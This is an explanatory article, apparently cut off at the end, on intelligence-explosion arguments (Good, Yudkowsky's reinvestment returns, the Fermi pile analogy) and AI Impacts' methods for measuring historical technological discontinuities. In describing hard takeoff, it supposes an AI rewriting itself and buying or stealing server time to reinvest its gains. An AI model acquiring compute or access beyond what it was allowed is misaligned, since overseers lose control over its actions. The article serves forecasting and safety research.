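# Past technological jumps as evidence about an intelligence explosion

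## Intelligence explosions and the returns on reinvested intelligence

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which progress in artificial intelligence (AI) speeds up because AI systems do the work of improving AI. For most of the field's history, humans have done this work, and their intelligence has stayed about the same from one generation of machines to the next. If AI systems take over, each improvement will also make them better at producing the next one. People who study the future of AI have argued for decades over whether this feedback would make progress keep accelerating, and how quickly. Nobody has observed an intelligence explosion from start to finish, so much of the argument concerns indirect evidence, including how other technologies improved and how often they did so in sudden jumps.

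### Good's argument

The term "intelligence explosion" comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

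According to lukeprog's timeline *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), Good had already written of an intelligence "explosion" in 1959, and the mathematician John von Neumann came close to the idea in 1949. Von Neumann proposed that automata below a critical size can build only automata simpler than themselves, while those above it can build more complex ones. Good's explosion also has a threshold, since it begins only once a machine can design a better one.

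In an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) pointed out that evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, but only about a million of those years went into the human form. He inferred that the main difficulty was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with a baby's latent intelligence would then cost many times more, and one at the level of "the baby Newton" only a small percentage more than that. People could educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good used "explosive" to mean development far faster than any science had ever seen. He guessed the date would be 1978. He allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, but thought it "odds on" that it does not.

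Good's argument leads to an explosion only if the gains don't shrink too quickly as the process repeats, and he gave no reason why they wouldn't. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is better by one unit, the successor designs one that is better by half a unit, the next designs one that is better by a quarter, and so on. Every machine designs a better machine, as Good said, but the total improvement never exceeds two units.

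### The returns on cognitive reinvestment

Eliezer Yudkowsky took up this gap at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, California. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) treated the size of the gains as the key unknown. He called it the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much further improvement in intelligence results when improved intelligence is used to improve intelligence. The investment can be more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms. In a short summary he posted online, Yudkowsky asked whether the process would "die out or blow up".

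Yudkowsky asked how fast an AI could improve itself if it were trying to, with no obstacles beyond those already present in the world. He deliberately set aside the possibilities that governments might ban self-improving AI or that an AI's goals might give it no reason to improve quickly. If an AI could improve only slowly even when trying, bans and special designs would have little to prevent.

He illustrated the question with the first nuclear reactor. On 2 December 1942, Enrico Fermi and his colleagues started a fission reaction in a pile of uranium and graphite bricks on a rackets court at the University of Chicago. Whether the reaction grew depended on k, the average number of new neutrons produced by the fissions one neutron causes. The number of neutrons shrinks with each generation if k is below one and grows exponentially if k is above one. Adding bricks raised k because a neutron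 then had more chances to strike a uranium atom before it left the pile.

Fermi had calculated that k would pass one between the 56th and 57th layers of bricks. His team therefore inserted rods covered in cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, and then drew one rod out six inches at a time. After each pull the neutron level rose and then levelled off. At 3:25 p.m. Fermi ordered the rod out another twelve inches and predicted that this time the level would keep climbing. It doubled every two minutes, rising roughly 16,000-fold before the team shut the pile down 28 minutes later.

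At that point k was 1.0006. The growth was slow enough to control because about 0.6% of the neutrons from fission are "delayed", meaning that short-lived fission products emit them after the fission itself. The remaining "prompt" neutrons alone gave the pile a k of 0.9946, which is below one, so the reaction could grow only as fast as the delayed neutrons arrived. If prompt neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, the neutron level would have doubled every tenth of a second, and the same fourteen doublings would have taken less than a second and a half. The speed of the reaction therefore depended on the length of each cycle as well as on the return per cycle.

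Yudkowsky said he was not arguing by analogy. He noted that uranium atoms are not intelligent, and he used the pile only as a simple process to introduce a more complicated one. He also pointed out that Fermi understood neutrons well enough to predict which pull of the rod would start the climb, whereas nobody understands nearly as well how hard it is to improve a mind. Another difference he gave is that a capable agent looks for ways around obstacles, while uranium does nothing to remove a cadmium rod. For that reason Yudkowsky thought the problem was closer to economics than to physics, which is why he used "microeconomics" in his title.

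### Three values of k

With k as a metaphor for the return on reinvested intelligence, Yudkowsky sketched three positions.

If k is below one, the result is what he called an "intelligence fizzle". The argument for this outcome is that most interesting computing tasks require exponentially more computing power for each equal step in performance. An AI that puts work w into improving itself then gets a return of log(w), and reinvesting that return gives log(w + log(w)). If w is a million and the logarithms are base ten, the first return is 6, and reinvesting it adds less than three millionths. In that case, engineers might still build a machine as able as von Neumann, but millions of such machines would accomplish only logarithmically more than one, and human staff would be cheaper.

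A k slightly above one gives an "intelligence combustion". World economic output has grown roughly exponentially for many decades as clever people reinvested their discoveries. On this view, the move from human brains to computers changes nothing essential. No single AI has much effect in an economy of billions of people, so growth rises gradually to a higher rate as AI labour becomes cheaper. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to the economist Robin Hanson, while noting that Hanson had not confirmed the description. Growth could still be fast by ordinary standards, as Hanson had predicted a world economy that doubles in somewhere between a month and a year.

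The third position is the intelligence explosion proper, with a prompt k far above one. Its supporters point out that human evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. They add that humans have never been able to use their gains from agriculture, science or computing to make their brains bigger or faster, and an AI could. In this scenario k is "prompt" because the AI rewrites its own software or buys (or steals) time on existing servers, so it can reinvest its gains at once without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory. Yudkowsky, who expected this outcome, colloquially called it "hard takeoff" or "AI-go-FOOM".

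None of the three positions follows from the evidence offered for it. The case for a fizzle generalizes from particular search problems to intelligence as a whole. The case for combustion extends a growth record produced by humans with unchanging brains to a world in which the brains do change, and whether that extension is valid is the point in dispute. The case for an explosion relies on evolutionary time, which is at best a rough guide to how hard the same progress would be for an engineer. Yudkowsky called his one-sentence version of the evolutionary argument "incredibly oversimplified", though he reached much the same conclusion after a longer analysis. He also warned that the three positions are points on a spectrum, and that the single letter k stands for several quite different variables.

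### What Yudkowsky asked researchers to do

He next wanted formal work. Participants in the debate had mostly traded informal arguments, and he distrusted the habit of choosing one past event and treating AI as another of its kind. He proposed that researchers write each position as a set of return-on-investment curves, which are equations relating the total investment in some kind of intelligence to the output it yields, and then state which of those curves past observations rule out.

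Humans have about four times the cortex and six times the prefrontal cortex of chimpanzees, and Yudkowsky judged that in many important ways they get more than four times the real-world results. Anyone who claims that exponentially larger investments always yield only linear gains in intelligence has to explain this difference. Other observations are hard for optimists about returns to explain. The number of scientific papers grows exponentially, yet it is doubtful that the world changed more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. Yudkowsky did not think such facts cancel out. Since they are all true, a good model has to be compatible with all of them.

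He divided the work into three stages. Researchers would first formalize each position, to see whether any set of curves is consistent with it and what else those curves imply. They would then build a common model, with a table showing which assumptions lead to which outcomes and which historical observations count against them. The last stage, by far the hardest, was to give every plausible combination of curves a starting probability, favouring simple and regular ones. Researchers would then update those probabilities on the historical record and derive a forecast. He compared the project to a doctoral thesis or something larger, and hoped that economists would take it on.

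He thought even a successful model would yield only a few crude yes-or-no answers and no precise schedule, and he expected early attempts to end in "Dunno". This is a weakness of the plan, because if the historical record fits many different curves, specifying those curves carefully won't show which one is right. Direct measurements of the returns within AI research would help more, but researchers attempted those only later.

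### Fast or slow, smooth or abrupt

Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. The questions Yudkowsky thought worth pursuing include two about takeoff that people often confuse. He asked how steep the curve of self-improvement would be near the human level, because that determines whether the world has time to react. He asked separately whether early growth would be smooth or "jerky", because smooth growth gives people more reason to be calm about a system that is currently improving slowly. CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, makes the same distinction between speed, which is how quickly AI becomes superintelligent, and continuity, which is a measure of "surprise".

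A takeoff can be smooth and still very fast. If a measure of AI ability doubled every month for a year, it would end the year about four thousand times higher, yet anyone who had extended the curve from the first few months would have predicted every later value. Cotra and Piper describe a more concrete case in *Continuous doesn't mean slow*. Once a laboratory has AI that can fully replace its employees, it can multiply its workforce by 100,000, and if those AIs do AI research, they could develop vastly superhuman systems in under a year. This could happen without any single advance breaking from the trend before it.

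Progress can also be abrupt but still slow overall. Suppose a measure improves by 1% a year, gains 20% overnight from a single invention, and then goes back to 1% a year. The invention delivers about eighteen years of progress, but the measure still needs another half-century to reach twice its starting value.

The Chicago Pile, a heap of uranium bricks, counts as a smooth case because its neutron level rose along an unbroken curve. Yudkowsky remarked that it was still not smooth enough for policy purposes. Evidence about how often technologies jump therefore bears directly on whether takeoff will be abrupt, but much less on how fast it would be, because a process with no jumps can still double every month.

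### AI Impacts

Researchers at AI Impacts, a small project that Katja Grace and Paul Christiano founded in 2014, looked for such jumps. Grace, the lead researcher, has a background in philosophy and economics. The project is based at MIRI, which also published Yudkowsky's report. Its questions include how rapidly AI will develop near the human level and how much notice people will have of disruptive change.

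It did this work on little money. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Katja Grace*, reports a recommendation of $49,310 for one early grant. Open Philanthropy (2016) recommended $32,000 and later renewed its support with $100,000 over two years. A grant of $620,000, also over two years, came only in 2023, according to Open Philanthropy's list of grants.

Grace saw the feedback loop as less of a break with experience than Yudkowsky did. In her interview with Kumar, she observed that intelligent beings already do AI research and that their research already leads to better AI. She argued that people therefore have some evidence about the loop and should not talk as though it could spin out of control "at any speed". She suggested asking how much more capable AI becomes for each year of research effort, which is close to Yudkowsky's question about returns. The project was also gathering case studies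 of abrupt progress in technologies unrelated to AI.

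## Why AI Impacts looked for jumps in past technology

*The Biggest Technological Leaps* (Grace, 2015) opens with the example of explosives to explain why AI Impacts was collecting cases of past jumps. The weight of explosive needed to destroy one tree stump in the year 800 could destroy more than three in the 1930s, and about nine thousand a decade later, with the first nuclear weapons. Grace estimated that nuclear weapons brought about 6,000 years of progress at the earlier rate all at once, and asked whether AI might make a similar jump.

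Some observers already expected AI progress to jump, and Grace listed four of their reasons. Software seems open to sudden insights, and a developer can use a new algorithm without building a factory. Intelligence might rest on a few simple ideas. AI that improves itself could also speed up the writing of software, which is the feedback loop at the centre of Yudkowsky's report.

### The stated motives

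AI Impacts explained its motives most fully on the project's main page, *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015). The staff argued that if advanced AI arrives in a large jump, it is more likely to shift power sharply, to come sooner than people predicted, and to be disruptive and dangerous. To see why power might shift, suppose one laboratory is three months ahead of its rivals. If AI improves steadily, that lead gives it a slightly better system. But if a jump worth decades of progress happens during those three months, the laboratory briefly has a system that its rivals had no reason to expect for a generation.

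AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* argues that the value of planning for some scenarios depends on how likely a large jump is. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. Some people plan for a future in which one party gains a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. Others plan for a single moment of deployment on which everything depends. AI Impacts thought that both scenarios arguably require a large jump. Not everyone accepts this. LessWrong's *AI takeoff* collection includes *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, an essay by Daniel Kokotajlo, who became one of the four main authors on AI Impacts' 2020 write-up.

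Grace also thought it was good to ask early whether AI would advance in a jump, because the answer would tell people which other evidence to collect. If AI improves steadily, a forecaster can learn a lot from the current rate of progress, the distance left to cover and the pace at which machines replace workers. These indicators are much less informative if the decisive advance will break with the trend, and researchers would then do better to study how to prepare or how to get a warning.

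Katja Grace had a hint that AI researchers might expect a jump. Very preliminary evidence suggested that they implied a much later date for human-level AI when asked how fast their field was moving than when asked for the date directly. An abrupt advance on the way would reconcile the two answers. The hint later became weaker. In the podcast interview *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace* (Filan, 2021), she said that the two methods gave reasonably close answers in AI Impacts' larger 2016 survey. But she recalled that respondents with long careers in the field still implied a date hundreds of years away.

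AI Impacts also chose the topic because people disagreed about it. Historical records could settle at least part of that disagreement, since claims about how often technologies jump are claims about the past.

### From past trends to a forecast about AI

AI Impacts looked at past trends to estimate how often technological progress jumps. That base rate helps estimate how likely AI progress is to be continuous, which in turn informs views of takeoff.

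AI Impacts staff wanted a base rate for large technological jumps, meaning how often they happen in comparable cases. They gathered dated records, such as the longest bridge span and the fastest Atlantic crossing, and looked for advances that put a record at least ten years ahead of its trend. Because they had chosen trends that they thought might contain large jumps, they offered the result only as a "loose upper bound" for similar technologies. Finding few jumps would therefore be informative, since jumps are probably even rarer in other technologies, but finding many would reveal little about technology in general.

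Counting jumps this way leaves out the question of reinvestment. A record of bridge spans gives the length of the longest bridge at each date, but not how many engineers worked on bridges or how much each bridge taught them about building the next. An advance counts as a jump if it is large for the time it took, regardless of the effort that went into it. Returns in Yudkowsky's sense compare an improvement with the intelligence that people or machines invested to get it, but the records contain only the improvement.

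AI Impacts planned to use the historical frequency of jumps as a starting point, then update it with evidence specific to AI. The result depends heavily on the starting point. Suppose one comparable technology in ten sees a jump, and some fact about AI is three times as likely to be true of technologies that jump as of those that don't. That fact triples the odds of a jump from 1:9 to 3:9, which raises the probability from 10% to 25%. If only one technology in a thousand sees a jump, the same fact raises the probability from 0.1% to about 0.3%.

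AI Impacts made the adjustment in words, without numbers like these. The staff reviewed eleven arguments for expecting a jump near AGI. One was that intelligence may be so simple that researchers could discover it in one or two steps. The staff replied that people have invented many simple things before. Even if simple inventions are unusually likely to cause jumps, the chance of a jump is still low because jumps are rare.

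Another argument was that a developer who has built one AGI system can cheaply make vast numbers of copies. The staff pointed out that the same is true of nearly all software. A new audio player can spread to many machines, but on each it replaces a player that was only slightly worse. Both replies depend on the base rate of jumps, because the features supposedly peculiar to AI are also found in technologies that mostly did not jump. The staff found none of the eleven arguments convincing, but called the question open.

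The feedback loop was one of the eleven arguments. The staff observed that an intelligence explosion would not strictly be a discontinuity, because each step would be only a little faster than the last, though growth might become so fast that people would experience it as one. They set the argument aside, reasoning that positive feedback loops are common but very rarely grow fast enough, for long enough, to dominate events. The search gave this claim no direct support, because it had counted jumps, not how often feedback loops lead to runaway growth. The staff said the case for an explosion would be strengthened by either a strong reason to expect an unusually fast and persistent loop or a quantitative model in which the measured relationships between the variables imply very fast growth. Such a model is close to what Yudkowsky had asked for in 2013, and Grace told Filan in 2021 that she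 had not yet seen one.

Grace pointed out to Filan that a technology is much more likely to jump at some point in its history than at one particular level of progress. If a technology jumps once per century, for example, the chance of a jump in a given decade is about one in ten. Jumps near the human level matter most for takeoff, so a base rate for whole histories overstates the risk of a jump at that level.

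In the same interview, Grace said the search was done partly in the hope of learning whether an intelligence explosion would "appear out of nowhere". By her account, one could start almost without warning if AI systems went from barely helping with AI research one month to doing most of it the next, but that would require a jump in how useful AI is for research. If jumps are rare, that usefulness will probably grow gradually, and people will be able to see AI's contribution to its own development increase.

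A gradual takeoff could still be fast. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, a 2020 essay on LessWrong, accepts that we should be less confident in a discontinuous takeoff, but argues that many of the original arguments for a fast one still hold. So even if AI progress doesn't jump, we need to know the returns on reinvestment to judge how fast takeoff would be.

### Progress "without feedback"

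AI Impacts acknowledges this limit in one of its labels. The project files its methodology page under "Historical Continuity of Progress", and the AI Impacts wiki puts that heading in a section on the pace of AI progress "without feedback". That section also includes work on how long AI takes to go from weak to expert human performance. The blog has a separate category for "Intelligence explosion".

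The label "without feedback" covers only part of the project. The wiki files the case studies under "takeoff speed" and the main page under AI timelines, so the filing is weak evidence of what the staff intended. The label still describes the data accurately, because people did the research that led to longer bridges and faster aircraft, with no contribution from the earlier bridges and aircraft themselves. The evidence therefore applies most directly while humans do most of the AI research, and it may stop being a guide when AI systems take over that research.

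In 2021, Grace conceded to Filan that the search for jumps was more about progress before "crossover" than after it. Crossover, a term she believed the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses, is the point at which AI becomes good enough to help substantially with building more AI. She considered a strong intelligence explosion "a sufficiently weird thing" that she would not dismiss it just because other technologies lack big discontinuities.

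AI Impacts later asked machine learning researchers about the loop directly, in a 2023 survey. According to Future of Life Institute's *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*, 53% of respondents thought an intelligence explosion at least 50% likely. The survey defined it as a feedback loop that makes technological progress more than ten times faster within less than five years. This is evidence of what researchers believe, and few of them can have based their answers on measurements of the loop.

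### What each question requires

Measuring the returns on research requires records of the effort and the results, and a model that connects the two. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* describes a common choice of model, the "Jones model" from economics. The input might be the number of AI researchers, and the output might be software efficiency, meaning how well an algorithm uses computing power in training. One way to express the returns is r, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort.

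A count of jumps doesn't determine r. Suppose two technologies each improve fourfold over the same twenty years, along the same smooth curve, but cumulative research effort doubles for the first and rises sixteenfold for the second. A search for jumps would give the same result for both, which is that there were none. But a fourfold improvement is two doublings, so r is 2 for the first technology, which took one doubling of effort, and 0.5 for the second, which took four.

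If the technology were AI that did all its own research on a fixed stock of computers, this difference would determine whether progress sped up or slowed down, even though the two technologies had identical histories while humans did the work. Each doubling of cumulative effort requires twice as much new work as the one before. With an r of 2, the AI becomes four times as productive with each doubling, so each doubling takes half as long as the last. With an r of 0.5, its productivity rises by only about 40%, so each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the last.

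Counting jumps requires much less data, only dates and levels of performance. But Grace told Filan that the hard part is often finding enough data from just before a supposed jump. Sometimes an advance looks sudden only because nobody recorded an earlier device that was almost as good.

AI Impacts' staff knew that data on research effort would be useful. Their *Possible Empirical Investigations* lists projects they hoped to take up, including estimates of the AI field's past and present size, the ratio of spending on hardware to spending on researchers, and changes in the number of mathematicians, scientists and engineers. They thought such questions might take relatively little work to resolve. Grace had also studied the rate of improvement in several kinds of algorithm in 2013. But even with good data, the model is a source of error. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*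 attributes much of the continuing disagreement to flawed data and flawed models.

### Reasons given and reasons inferred

AI Impacts did not describe its search for jumps as a replacement for Yudkowsky's question, though the search could be read as recasting that question in a form that can be answered from historical records. Grace had helped edit Yudkowsky's report as a junior employee at MIRI. By 2021 she did not remember it well, but she thought of at least some of AI Impacts' work as belonging to the field he had called for in it. Her distinction between progress before and after crossover counts against seeing the search as a replacement, because it means the two questions cover different periods. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that interviewed Grace in 2018, also listed the frequency of jumps and the arguments for a fast takeoff as separate research questions.

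Grace gave mostly practical reasons for looking outside AI. When a question is too hard to answer directly, AI Impacts breaks it down until it reaches one that it can answer, which can be as remote from AI as whether good cotton gins existed just before Eli Whitney's. She also told Filan that other technologies offer many more cases than AI does, and that people tend not to check abstract claims against what has happened. She thought the natural way to test a claim that AI is likely to jump is to see whether other things jump and then whether AI differs from them. She added that historical projects were easier for her to run because her background was not in machine learning.

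Two other reasons seem likely, although Grace did not state them. A project with so little money had reason to prefer evidence from published records. And in 2015 no AI system did enough AI research for anyone to measure the loop directly, so a study of reinvestment would also have had to rely on indirect evidence.

### From a short list to the 2020 write-up

In January 2015 Grace's collection had a couple of very large jumps, a couple of smaller ones and many uncertain cases. The most interesting after nuclear weapons was high-temperature superconductivity, where a new class of materials appeared to have delivered about 150 years of progress in 1986. AI Impacts published the main page of the investigation on 2 February. In July it announced two grants, including $8,700 from the Future of Humanity Institute to support the project until September.

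On 7 August 2015, Grace announced in *Introducing research bounties* that AI Impacts would pay the public between $50 and $500 for an example of abrupt technological progress. The project guessed that it would pay about $500 for one as good as nuclear weapons. Under AI Impacts' bounty terms, the ideal example was an advance worth more than twenty years of normal progress that happened in less than a year. The staff preferred broad measures, because a sudden rise in the use of one version of a program is less interesting than a sudden rise in the use of a whole category of software. They also planned to pay less as examples accumulated. Hsu reported the offer in *Discover*, in *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise*, and noted that some of the project's funding came from Elon Musk.

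The bounty closed after 3 November 2016, with many entries still to check. Suggestions also came from questions that the staff posted on Facebook and Quora, and from image searches for graphs with abrupt changes. AI Impacts (2019) reported around ninety suggestions in total, of which about fifty remained unexamined or unfinished. These methods were useful for finding jumps but gave poor evidence of how often they happen. The staff acknowledged this, writing that they wanted to know roughly how easy large jumps are to find and in what situations they arise.

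AI Impacts reached its sceptical verdict on an AI jump before it had finished searching for past jumps. Grace (2018) posted *Will AI see sudden progress?* on the project's blog on 24 February 2018, and the review of the eleven arguments dates from about the same time. In that review, the staff called the base rate of large jumps "extremely low", but they had verified only around five examples of jumps larger than about ten years, so their judgement was provisional.

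Most of the systematic work came afterwards. Several people had contributed case studies since 2015 using different methods, and in 2019 the project tried to make the methods consistent. It published a group of case studies in February 2020. In April Grace reported that the investigation had grown to 37 trends, and the main page, which the staff updated that month, gives the total as 38. Its main authors were Grace, Rick Korzekwa, Asya Bergal and Kokotajlo. They credited Nuño Sempere, who had done his own detailed investigation of jumps in ship size and in the time taken to travel around the world.

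## How a jump is defined and measured

AI Impacts counts an advance as a jump, or discontinuity, when it pushes a measure of progress well above the level expected from its past trend. The size of a jump is the number of extra years the past trend would have taken to reach the new level. A jump of at least ten years is "substantial", and one of at least a hundred years is "large". AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes the procedure as of December 2019.

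In a reply quoted in the online post *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity*, Grace said that by a jump she usually means one system doing much better than a previous system. An AI system might improve abruptly partway through training, but she saw little importance in that unless the finished system was also far better than its predecessors.

### Choosing a metric

The staff started from their list of about ninety suggestions. Most inventions affect many metrics at once. Eli Whitney's cotton gin, a machine that removes the seeds from cotton, might have changed the amount of cotton a worker could clean in a day, the cost of producing a dollar's worth of clean cotton, the number of injuries or the number of gins in use. It could be a jump on one of these metrics and not on the others, so the staff had to choose a metric before they could judge whether it was a jump.

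The staff favoured metrics that seemed likely to contain a jump and had data that was easy to find. They left out metrics that nobody cares about, such as the number of live fish in Times Square. They also left out near-copies of metrics they already had. For example, if explosive power per gram jumps, then that figure divided by the number of people needed to detonate the bomb probably jumps too. Without some restriction of this kind, a researcher could produce as many jumps as they liked by inventing new metrics.

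*Historic trends in bridge span length* (2020) tracks the longest bridge span, where a span is the distance between two supports. AI Impacts chose this measure because a builder with more money can probably add spans more easily than make each one longer, so the record should reflect technology more than spending. The lengths come from Wikipedia lists, which the staff did not check for accuracy.

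When the evidence put a record somewhere between 10 and 12, the staff wrote down 10, the highest figure they were confident had been reached. This can make the next advance look too big, because it is measured from 10 even if the true figure was 12.

### Extending the past trend

For each new record, the staff looked at the trend up to that point. They assumed it was linear or exponential unless the data were very clearly something else, and they did not usually search for a better fit. They generally used a straight line if the records did not curve upwards, and leaned towards an exponential in doubtful cases. They needed at least two earlier records, because a rate of progress cannot be calculated from one.

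The staff calculated the past rate as the average rate of progress between the first and last records in the trend, without fitting a line through the records in between. The result therefore depends on where they judged the trend to start. For example, if a metric was flat from 1900 to 1967 and then climbed steeply, they might compare a record set in 1992 only with progress since 1967.

For a straight-line trend, let m0 be the first record in the trend, set in year t0. Let m1 be the last record before the advance, set in year t1, and let m2 be the new record, set in year t2. The past rate g is the total gain divided by the time it took:

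g = (m1 − m0) / (t1 − t0)

The jump is the new gain divided by that rate, minus the years that passed while people were making it:

jump in years = (m2 − m1) / g − (t2 − t1)

AI Impacts gives the example of a metric that stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new development takes it to 800. At the earlier rate, the gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the jump is 95 years.

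On an exponential trend, equal percentage gains count as equal progress, so logarithms replace the differences:

k = ln(m1 / m0) / (t1 − t0)

jump in years = ln(m2 / m1) / k − (t2 − t1)

Whether an exponential curve gives a smaller or larger jump than a straight line depends on whether the metric is rising or falling. If it is rising, an exponential through the same two records climbs above the straight line after the second record, so a new record is less far ahead of it and the jump is smaller. If the metric is falling, as travel times do, the exponential flattens out while the straight line keeps dropping, so the exponential gives a larger jump.

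The size of a jump in the speed of travel around the world depends on the scale used to measure progress. In Nuño Sempere's *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, the advance of 1870, when liners and trains replaced long expeditions, is a jump of 740 years if progress is measured in days saved and 1,986 years if it is measured in the logarithm of travel time. Yuri Gagarin's orbit in 1961 is a jump of one year on the first scale and 27.5 years on the second, so the choice of scale determines whether it counts as substantial. The logarithmic scale is better here because a straight line fitted to travel times in days would soon predict negative times.

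### The George Washington Bridge

*Description vs simulated prediction* (Korzekwa, 2020) illustrates what a jump is with the George Washington Bridge, which opened in 1931 with a main span of 1,067 m. The American Society of Civil Engineers' page *George Washington Bridge* describes this as "virtually double" the span of its largest predecessor. The record for the longest suspension bridge span had risen from 176 m in 1826 to 564 m in 1929, a gain of 388 m in 103 years, or about 3.8 m a year. The new bridge added 503 m, which would have taken about 134 years at that rate. It opened only two years after the previous record, so the size of the jump is about 132 years of progress at the old rate.

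Other reasonable trends give jumps of different sizes. An exponential curve through the same two records implies growth of about 1.1% a year and a jump of 54 years, which is substantial but no longer large. A straight line starting from the 1869 record gives 166 years, and one starting from a Tibetan bridge of 1430 gives 586. The bridge is decades ahead of all these trends, so the existence of the jump is much more certain than its size.

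A jump also becomes part of the past trend, so a later advance of the same size counts as a smaller jump. The George Washington Bridge raised the average rate since 1826 from 3.8 m to about 8.5 m a year. When the Golden Gate Bridge added 213 m in 1937, AI Impacts measured a jump of 19 years. At the rate that held before 1931, the jump would have been about 51 years.

### Telling a break from noise

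A best-guess trend always misses some later records, and a large miss is not very surprising if the past data are few or erratic. In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) therefore judged whether each jump clearly departed from an established trend. She explains that the vaguer the trend, the bigger a jump has to be to fall clearly outside it. AI Impacts calls the jumps that passed "robust". This judgement greatly affects the final count, because the calculation alone turned up 88 substantial jumps in 38 trends.

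For bridge spans, the calculation finds eight substantial jumps, four of them large. The staff tried a few other straight-line trends, and five of the eight counted as jumps every time. The case study also calls these five "robust", but only in the sense that they survive small changes to the line. Grace judged that only the George Washington Bridge clearly broke from what came before, since the record as a whole is not very smooth.

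The judgement follows no formula, so two careful people could disagree about a particular bridge. But a fixed statistical test would need a reliable estimate of the noise in each trend, and many of these trends had only a handful of records before the jump.

### The Great Eastern

The choice of curve matters most for the *Great Eastern*, a British passenger steamship launched in 1858 that was about six times larger by volume than any other ship afloat. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* compares it with the Royal Navy's largest warships because the staff had no long record of the largest ships of every kind.

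This substitution is safer than it looks, because the world record can't have risen much faster than the navy's on average. The largest ship in the world can't be smaller than the largest British warship, so the world record must have started at least as high as the navy's. Just before the *Great Eastern*, the two were almost equal. The *Persia*, the world's largest ship when it was launched three years earlier, was only slightly bigger by tonnage than the biggest warships.

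Tonnage is an old estimate of a ship's cargo capacity based on its length and width. The tonnage of the largest warship rose from 1,522 in 1637 to 3,853 in 1855, an average of about 0.43% a year, or one doubling every 163 years. At 22,990 tons, the *Great Eastern* was a little over two and a half doublings ahead, a jump of 416 years. Measured by displacement, the weight of water a ship pushes aside, the jump is 407 years.

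But the warship records don't follow an exponential very well, because growth sped up towards the end. AI Impacts found that a hyperbola fits better. A hyperbola of this kind rises faster and faster and reaches infinity at a definite date. The formula is

tonnage = (1 / (c × year + d))^(1/3)

where c and d are constants fitted to the data. If this formula holds, one divided by the cube of the tonnage falls along a straight line. For the warships that line reaches zero in about 1869, and the tonnage is then infinite.

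The *Great Eastern* is only 11 years ahead of the hyperbola by tonnage and 13 by displacement. The curve predicts ships of every size by 1869, 11 years after the launch, so even a ship a thousand times larger would have counted as a jump of 11 years. Measuring against the same hyperbola also removes every substantial jump from the navy's own records.

Neither result measures the ship's lead well. The exponential probably exaggerates it, because it relies on an average over two centuries, mostly before steam engines and iron hulls. The hyperbola fits the past but predicts something impossible. Sempere found that no ship exceeded the *Great Eastern* in length until 1899, which suggests a lead of 41 years. Even that may overstate the technological lead, because the *Great Eastern* lost money and shipowners had little reason to copy it.

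### Describing the past or testing a forecast

One way to choose between curves is to decide what the measurement is for. Korzekwa separates describing how progress happened from finding out how wrong a forecaster would have been at the time, two purposes that AI Impacts had sometimes confused. They usually require the same calculation, but transatlantic travel is an exception. Steamships were crossing the Atlantic faster and faster when aircraft arrived, and nobody could yet tell whether the trend was linear or exponential. Later voyages showed that it was linear, which puts the first transatlantic flight about 500 years ahead of the trend. A forecaster who had seen only the earlier records would probably have extended an exponential and been wrong by much less.

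Forecasters also lacked records that historians now have. It is plausible that nobody in 1945 knew the state of both the American and the German nuclear weapons programmes.

AI Impacts mostly chose to describe jumps relative to past trends rather than estimate how surprising they were. Korzekwa argued that descriptions are easier to reuse and to compare across technologies, and don't require guessing what an imaginary forecaster would have thought. The drawback is that the size of a jump doesn't show how surprising it was. People who knew that engineers were building a bridge with a 1,067 m span would not have been surprised when it opened, however far the span was above the trend.

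### First instances, stagnation and new trends

The formula breaks down when a metric starts from zero. AI Impacts gives the example of the number of Xootr scooters in the world, which presumably went from zero to one on the first day of production. The past rate was zero, so the jump would be infinite. AI Impacts excluded such cases because every metric that begins at zero has one, and they would outnumber the jumps in progress that was already under way. The count of past jumps is therefore not direct evidence about whether AGI could "start high" on some important metric.

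A long pause followed by a sudden catch-up doesn't count as a jump either. Suppose the bridge record had stayed at 564 m for a hundred years after 1929 and then risen by 377 m in a single day. That rise equals a hundred years of progress at the old rate, but a hundred years have also passed, so the jump is zero. Subtracting the elapsed time helps because old records are full of gaps, and each gap would otherwise look like a pause followed by a leap. But people living through such a catch-up would find it abrupt, and the measure leaves out this kind of change, which is a real limitation when asking whether AI could change quickly after a quiet period.

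The staff also had to decide when to treat faster progress as a new trend. They kept the old trend after one unusually large advance, but after two in a row they generally began a new trend at the third record. A lasting change in the growth rate can therefore appear as one or two jumps.

Suppose a metric, recorded once a year, rises by one unit a year for a century and then by twenty units a year. The first record after the change is a jump of 19 years. The average past rate is then about 1.2 units a year, so the second record is a jump of about 16 years. The staff would measure the third record against the new trend and find no jump. The calculation gives two substantial jumps, although the slope changed only once.

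If people record the same metric every month, there are no substantial jumps. Each month's gain is about twenty months of progress at the old rate, so the first monthly record is only about nineteen months ahead. By the end of the year the metric is nineteen years ahead of the old trend, but no single step was big enough to count. Grace describes something similar in the land speed record, where the rate of progress changed suddenly but new records came too close together for any one to be far ahead.

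### The trouble with calendar years

AI Impacts measures jumps in years of progress, which lets it compare metres, tons and degrees on one scale. But a year of progress is a much larger change on a fast trend than on a slow one.

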